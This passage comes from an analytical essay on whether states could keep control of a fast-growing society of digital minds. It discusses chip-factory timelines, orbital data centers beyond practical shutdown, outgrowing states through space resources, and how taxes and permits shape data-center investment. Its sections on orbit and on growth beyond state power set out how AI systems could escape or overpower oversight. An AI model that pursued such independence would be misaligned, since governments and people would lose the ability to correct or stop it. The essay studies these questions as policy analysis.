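Such a gap is most likely in chips. Forethought observes that no country could make advanced chips on its own without a large short-term loss, and imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. A digital economy that doubled every year would make up that loss in about 19 months, or in seven weeks if it doubled every month. It might well accept that loss for independence, so the state would have to act before the society was ready to do so.

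### Three thousand years to build a chip factory

TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021, and the plant started producing chips in volume in late 2024. If a digital society needed three years to build a similar factory, then at a speed ratio of 1,000 its minds would live through 3,000 subjective years before the factory produced its first chip.

They could spend that time improving the design, but a government would have three calendar years to notice the construction of such a large building. Even a state that took 60 days for each response could respond 18 times before the factory opened.

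The three years it takes to build a chip factory also cast doubt on Hanson's monthly doubling. An economy that doubled every month would grow almost 70 billion times larger in that time, using only chips from older factories. Monthly doubling therefore requires digital minds that can build chip factories in weeks. If they learn to do that, the state loses its three years of warning at about the same time.

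The Earth also has no obvious place to build unobserved. States claim nearly all its land. At sea, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies, and any navy may board a ship that has no nationality. A floating data center would therefore either be subject to a government's law or lack legal protection.

### Computers above every country

Several companies want to put data centers in orbit, where sunlight is free and sites need no zoning approval. China launched the first 12 of a planned 2,800 computing satellites in May 2025. That November, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip and used it to train a very small language model. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites. Google plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027.

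The plans for data centers in orbit are far larger than anything their backers have tested. Generating a gigawatt of solar power in orbit takes about three square kilometers of panels at 25% efficiency. With no air or water to carry heat away, the satellites have to radiate it. A radiator at 27 degrees Celsius gives off at most about 460 watts per square meter from each side, so a gigawatt needs more than a square kilometer of radiators. If the equipment weighs 20 kilograms per kilowatt, close to the figure for a Starlink satellite, the total is 20,000 tons, or 200 flights of a rocket that can lift 100 tons. Launching it would cost $30 billion at $1,500 a kilogram, among the lowest prices of the mid-2020s, or $4 billion at the $200 a kilogram that Google thinks possible by the mid-2030s.

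Repairs are a bigger obstacle to independence than launch prices. In data centers on Earth, technicians replace failed chips every day. If 5% of an orbital site's chips failed for good each year and nobody could replace them, the site would lose 23% of its computing power in five years, and the remaining chips would be out of date by then. The site would need regular deliveries from Earth, and few organizations can make them. SpaceX carried out 134 of the world's 261 launches in 2024 and China 68, according to City AM's *How capitalism will conquer space*. An American company and a Chinese government program together accounted for 77% of launches, which makes rockets as much of a chokepoint as chips.

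Computers in orbit would also remain under a state's jurisdiction. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space, whichever countries it passes over. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do there and requires them to authorize and continually supervise it. Operators could look for a lenient state of registry, as shipowners do, but that state would still be responsible under the treaty.

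A state with legal jurisdiction over a digital society would have less effective control over it in orbit than on land. The registering state can order the company's staff to shut the satellites down, close the ground stations and refuse further launches, but it cannot send someone to disconnect the power. With its own solar panels, an orbital society could last for years after a cutoff, until its chips failed or it ran out of propellant and fell out of orbit. The state could still destroy it. In November 2021 Russia shot down one of its own old satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. A government that depends on its own satellites would be reluctant to do this. In orbit, the state therefore loses the small, believable cuts that Schelling recommended and is left with the kind of threat he thought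 least likely to work.

Fast minds in orbit would find live conversation with minds on the ground tedious. Light takes 3.3 thousandths of a second to travel 500 kilometers up and back, which a mind at a speed ratio of 1,000 would experience as a pause of more than three seconds. Minds in the same tight cluster of satellites could still talk easily with each other.

### Growing larger than the state

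A society that is self-sufficient in space may not need to resist a state, because it could become much larger than the state. Bostrom and Shulman argue that rapidly growing populations of robots and digital minds would make unclaimed resources, especially in space, far more important. A society with access to those resources could quickly outgrow societies without it, leaving them powerless in a conflict. Bostrom and Shulman consider a race to grow more likely than a damaging early attack. Once one side is overwhelmingly stronger, it can coerce the other with little loss to itself. They also note that most of the solar system's resources lie beyond Earth, so today's borders and property rights don't provide a stable way to divide them.

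The reason for a digital economy to move into space is to get more energy. People use about 20 terawatts, and the sunlight that strikes Earth carries almost 9,000 times as much. Energy use would reach that limit after 13 doublings, which would take 13 years in Binder's economy and just over one year in Hanson's. Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth, so far more energy is available in space.

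A Forethought post leaves open whether the first to reach space could take nearly everything. If countries claimed resources in proportion to their economies, their shares would not change, but a temporary lead could become permanent. The post also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, which is closer to the case of a digital society. A company with $1 trillion of physical capital that doubled every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion everyone else owns. The post argues that this probably would not happen because the first doublings after AGI would probably take about a year, though a later note calls it more plausible than the post suggested. The company would also have to keep governments from intervening throughout its growth.

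A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a long enough head start in AI, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Physical leverage consists of the ability to attack or to impose such an embargo.

The law does not prohibit such growth. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim territory in space, but the United States and Luxembourg let their companies own the resources they extract there. Bostrom and Shulman want states to supplement the treaty to reduce the risk of conflict over these resources.

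States would still have some time to act after the first launch. A factory on the moon with a millionth of Earth's industrial capacity would need 20 doublings to catch up, even if Earth's capacity did not grow. That would take 20 years at Binder's rate and 20 months at Hanson's. At first, the factory would also depend on chips and spare parts sent by rocket.

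## Whether states that need digital investment still tax and restrict it

A government can cut off a data center only after it is built. Before then, a company can avoid the country's taxes and inspectors by building elsewhere, without having to threaten anyone. Governments that want the investment may therefore give up powers over data centers years before a dispute in which they would need them.

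### Punishment without a conspiracy

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, explained in *Politics and Markets* (1977) why governments often restrain themselves. In a market economy, business owners decide where to put factories, which technology to use and how many people to employ. The government cannot order them to invest, so it has to make investing attractive. If they invest too little, people lose their jobs and blame the government. As Blokland recounts in *Politics is no Match for Business*, Lindblom thought any official who understood this would favor business without having to be "bribed, duped, or pressured."

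In a 1982 article, Lindblom described unemployment as an automatic punishment for reform. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, gives the example of a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Each employer would hire fewer people or move abroad because that suited its own business, with no need to coordinate a protest. Knowing this, no party proposes such a law. This makes the theory hard to test, since there is no record of laws that nobody proposes.

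Competition among digital firms helps a government that wants to cut one of them off, but it helps less when the government wants new investment. The firms may all respond to a tax in the same way, with or without coordinating. Young, Banerjee and Schwartz argue in *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy* that American companies sometimes deliberately withheld investment during Barack Obama's presidency while demanding policy changes.

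Blokland's example is the factory that Tesla opened near Berlin in 2022. To attract it, the state of Brandenburg changed zoning plans, allowed the company to clear forest and promised new roads. Germany also offered a subsidy of €1.14 billion for a battery plant, which Tesla later declined. Yet Tesla had to build on provisional permits while officials heard objections and ran environmental tests, and production began about eight months late. Brandenburg's ministers wanted the factory, but they could not make the courts and permit offices move as fast as Tesla wanted.

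Companies also lose political fights outright. *How does business power operate?* (Babic, Huijzer and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Dutch government planned in 2018 to abolish a tax on dividends, which would have benefited several large multinationals, but then dropped the plan. The paper stresses that companies' power depends on what politicians believe the companies will do, whether or not the belief is correct. In this case, the worry that companies would leave had some basis, since Unilever gave up its Dutch parent company in 2020 and Shell moved its headquarters to London in 2022, though both kept large operations in the Netherlands.

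More systematic evidence partly supports Lindblom. Swank, in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, studied 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984 and found that governments tended to cut corporate taxes when business investment was low, especially during economic crises. Lindblom's theory predicts this, but a government might also cut taxes in a slump because its economists recommend it.

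### A tax that need not reduce investment

Drezner's phrase about the structural dependence of capital on the state reverses the title of *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*. In that paper, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) examined mathematically whether governments must leave owners their profits to keep them investing. They concluded that, with the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued investment. But people who expect such a policy may invest less before it takes effect, even if it does not reduce investment afterward.

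An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that investing I million dollars returns 20√I million dollars. Each extra dollar then returns 10/√I dollars, which falls as I grows. Without a tax, an investor stops at $100 million, where an extra dollar returns exactly one dollar. A 50% tax on returns halves what that dollar earns, so the investor stops at $25 million. If the investor can deduct the investment from taxable income, the tax also halves what each dollar of investment costs, and the investor again stops at $100 million.

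Now suppose the tax rate is zero when the investor builds but will be 50% when the returns come in. The deduction is worth nothing at a zero rate, so the investor again chooses 25.

| Tax | Investment | Return | State gets | Investor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 50%, no deduction | 25 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 50%, full deduction | 100 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 0% now, 50% expected later | 25 | 100 | 50 | 25 |

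The state collects the same amount from all three versions of the tax, but with the deduction in force the investor builds four times as much and makes twice the profit. In effect, the state pays half the cost and takes half the return, so any project worth doing without the tax is still worth doing. More generally, if investors deduct at the rate t_now and later pay t_later, they choose

I = 100 × ((1 − t_later) / (1 − t_now))²

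Politicians can therefore reduce investment just by debating a tax. If investors see a 40% chance that a 50% tax will pass, and they care only about the average outcome, they plan for a rate of 20% and invest 64. They will have built less even if the bill fails. The legislature could prevent this by promising to let investors deduct earlier investments at the new rate, but companies that know how host governments treated mines and oil wells after construction might not believe the promise.

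If a legislature takes about a year to pass a tax, fast minds would have centuries of subjective time to anticipate it, and they could start worrying before anyone drafted the bill. But the state's loss depends more on what they would otherwise have built in that year than on how long the year feels to them. An economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. If fear of the tax cut its growth to 25% a month, it would grow only about 15-fold, leaving the state far less to tax.

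Expecting a restriction can also speed up construction, because investors who think a government will soon stop issuing building permits or start taxing equipment have a reason to build right away. A digital society could have its permit applications ready within minutes of the first rumor. A government that wants to slow construction would then do better to impose a short pause immediately and debate the permanent rules afterward.

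The example also leaves out other countries. An investor who keeps 50 under the deductible tax might keep 80 in a country that taxes the same profit at 20%, and would then move there unless moving costs at least 30. The tax may therefore change where the investor builds, even though it does not change how much they want to build.

### Land stays where it is

Economists have long liked taxing land because its owners cannot move it or make less of it. Suppose a site rents for $10 million a year and the government takes half the rent. Tenants will not pay more, because the site is worth no more to them than before. The owner keeps $5 million and the price of the site falls by about half, but the land remains available. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the American writer Henry George proposed replacing other taxes with a tax on the rent of land.

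The tax must fall on the land alone, because a company can avoid a tax on the value of the building or the computers by putting them elsewhere. Land is a small part of the cost of a data center, and most sites have substitutes. A digital society that can find an equally good site abroad will not pay much rent for this one, so a tax on that rent will bring in little.

Hanson's cities would be easier to tax. Fast minds have to live close together to meet comfortably, so land in another country is a poor substitute for a plot in the center. Rents there could be enormous, mostly because of the other minds nearby. A government could take a large share of those rents without driving anyone out, unless the whole city agreed to move at once. It could do the same with grid connection permits, which are also scarce and tied to a place.

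### Taxing what the computers do

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues that governments should tax AI where people use it. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. Under a 10% token tax, a company would pay the government 10 cents on every dollar it billed. The tax would apply only to sales to final customers, not to a chatbot that one business sells to another. A country with no data centers could still tax its residents' use, and an AI company could not avoid the tax by moving its servers.

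The tax would require a reliable count of tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running the model check the count from outside, without access to the model. If that fails, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model's inner workings. The first two methods still have unsolved technical problems, so enforcement would have to start with these audits. That weakens the claim that governments could enforce the tax with existing tools. If a company ran its own copy of a free model, there would be no outside cloud provider to report on it.

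Irwin and colleagues consider the objections that high taxes might drive innovative companies abroad or keep AI too expensive to spread widely. They reply that governments could exempt small companies and wait until AI profits are very large. They also consider that powerful countries might block the tax, as the United States tried to do by threatening tariffs over European digital services taxes. Groups of countries could resist such pressure better than one country alone, as the European Union did with its privacy and AI laws.

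States could also tax the arithmetic operations that computers perform, which may be easier to audit. Irwin and colleagues object that if a more efficient model produces the same text with half as many operations, the tax falls by half even though the text is worth just as much.

Taxing operations or electricity would probably still work better for a digital society than taxing sales to humans. Irwin and colleagues deliberately consider only an economy in which humans remain the main consumers. Digital minds would mostly trade with each other, and much of their activity would be private thought that nobody sells. An electricity tax would cover this activity, nearly all of which a tax on sales to humans would miss. If energy use rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson's cost figures suggest, a mind would also pay the same electricity tax per subjective year at any speed.

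In 2026 Virginia approved the first statewide American tax tied specifically to data centers' electricity use. The state continued to exempt the industry from another tax, at a cost of about a billion dollars (Taylor 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*).

### What American states offer

Virginia is one of 38 states that give data centers some kind of tax incentive, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Texas gives up more than $1 billion a year in tax revenue, Cobler and Mahajan (2026) report in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*. The state has also been slow to check whether companies meet the exemption's conditions. By July 2026, auditors had examined only 20 of the 138 data centers that had qualified and found that six fell short, Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas’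 multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*.

Local governments bear some of the cost of tax breaks. The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against rapid data center construction, says Amazon's tax breaks cost one Oregon school district $18 million in 2024.

West Virginia went further with a law that forbids its counties and towns to limit the creation of data centers "in any way". Lawmakers justified the law by citing investment, competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. The state could repeal it, but until then a town that objects to a data center cannot use zoning to stop it.

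So far this fits Lindblom's theory well. States compete for investment, and officials give companies privileges without being threatened. Secrecy also helps the companies. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 local governments with an existing, approved or proposed data center had signed a nondisclosure agreement about it, according to the AI Now Institute.

### When voters started to notice

Businesses tend to do worse in politics once the public pays attention. According to American Affairs, the political scientist Mark Smith studied more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest lobbying groups, took a position. He found that the Chamber usually lost unless public opinion was on its side. Another political scientist, Pepper Culpepper, uses the term "quiet politics" for issues voters ignore, where companies are most likely to win.

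Data centers became politically contentious in 2025. Local opponents blocked or delayed projects worth an estimated $156 billion that year, according to The Regulatory Review. The figure overstates the industry's losses, because companies will probably finish some of the delayed projects and build others elsewhere. But it shows that residents could stop projects that state governments were paying to attract.

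State governments then began to reconsider tax breaks for data centers. In 2026 Arizona froze its sales tax exemption through 2029 (Priest, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, 2026). Pennsylvania's House voted with support from both parties to end an exemption for equipment, after companies proposed 16 data centers in a single county (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry*, 2026). Washington's governor proposed removing the state's last exemption for new data centers and forbidding officials to sign secrecy agreements, though the legislature would have to approve the proposal (Robinson, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*).

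Losing an exemption could raise the cost of a project by 7% or more, according to *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026). In the earlier example, a 7% increase in the cost of investing would reduce investment from 100 to about 87. A sales tax on equipment is charged when a data center is built, whether or not it makes a profit, so it discourages investment more than a profit tax with a full deduction. A state that repeals its exemption therefore shows that it can stand up to the industry, though the tax it restores is not necessarily a good one.

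In 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued an executive order pausing new environmental permits for data centers that need 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts up to a year while the state writes new standards, and existing data centers can keep running. The legislature had passed a broader bill covering sites of 20 megawatts or more, but Hochul chose to act through the order. More than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centers, were reportedly waiting to connect to the state's grid.

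Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a planned data center that already had approval. Mills said she would otherwise have signed it.

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers. They favored limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*), approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejecting 13 that favored the industry. The approved measures included five complete bans and 12 partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a stricter review of new developments. A company was already building a $3 billion data center next to the town.

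According to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), more than half of the measures were in Ohio, which already has over 200 data centers. In a poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building more. But places that hold such votes are probably those where opposition is strongest, so the results do not show how the rest of the country would vote. Some of the measures were only advisory, and state governments may not let the local bans stand.

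### Ireland's shortage of electricity

A town that bans a data center can still use the AI services that companies run elsewhere. A country has more to lose, especially if it depends on technology companies as much as Ireland does. Corporation tax brings in more than a quarter of Irish tax revenue, and ten companies, several of them American technology firms, pay over half of that corporation tax.

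Data centers used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024. In 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to consider the strain on local supply before connecting more data centers, and the national grid operator effectively stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. The regulator eased this policy in December 2025. A new data center can now connect if it provides on-site or nearby generators or batteries that match its demand, and arranges for new renewable power to cover most of its yearly use.

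Ireland therefore spent about four years refusing investment from an industry it relied on. It was much more accommodating about taxes. When the European Commission ordered Apple in 2016 to pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes, the Irish government fought the order in court and lost in 2024. It feared that accepting the money would damage its reputation with investors, which is the kind of self-restraint Lindblom described.

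The difference probably has more to do with electricity than with political courage. Ireland could collect less tax, but it could not add power stations by the following winter, and blackouts would have angered both voters and existing companies. The case shows that a physical shortage can outweigh a government's wish for investment. It is weaker evidence that the government would have imposed the same limit to control what the data centers did if power had been plentiful.

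Easing the limit may also have weakened the state's physical leverage, because generators that relieve the grid in an emergency could let future operators run longer without grid power.

Singapore paused new data centers in 2019 and began admitting a few efficient ones in 2022. Meanwhile, developers built many in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. Singapore saved scarce land and power without losing the services, since its companies could use computers a few dozen kilometers away. But the pause would have left it with less control over those computers if it had wanted to govern them.

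### When the digital economy pays for the state

Lindblom's automatic punishment works mainly through jobs, and data centers provide so few that voters can refuse one and notice little change in unemployment. A Brookings Institution report found that data centers create some local jobs, but fewer than many supporters claim. Meta's planned Hyperion campus in Louisiana could cost more than $200 billion and permanently employ about 500 people, or roughly $400 million per job. Tesla's German factory cost about €5 billion and was to start with 12,000 workers, or roughly €400,000 per job.

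These cases show that governments can restrict companies whose data centers bring most local people higher electricity bills and little income. Governments might act differently if taxes from digital minds paid for pensions and hospitals, and these cases don't test that. A digital society that employed almost nobody might still be able to punish the state by paying less tax.

Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, is the closest current example of a government restricting digital investment it depends on. The industry provides roughly a third of the county's revenue and has helped keep other property taxes low. In 2025 the county still ended automatic approval for new data centers, so each proposal now needs a vote by elected officials. But the county keeps the taxes from its existing data centers, so it has not had to risk the money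 it already spends on schools.

A state might similarly find it easier to refuse growth than to cut off what it already has. Suppose it collects $100 billion a year, of which $80 billion comes from a digital economy that doubles every year. A one-year pause in construction would keep revenue at $100 billion rather than the $180 billion it would otherwise reach. Halving the power supply for a year might take away $40 billion that the state already spends. The pause would forgo more revenue, but hospitals and schools could carry on as before. If the government had already borrowed against the extra $80 billion or promised it to pensioners, even a pause would force it to break promises to voters.
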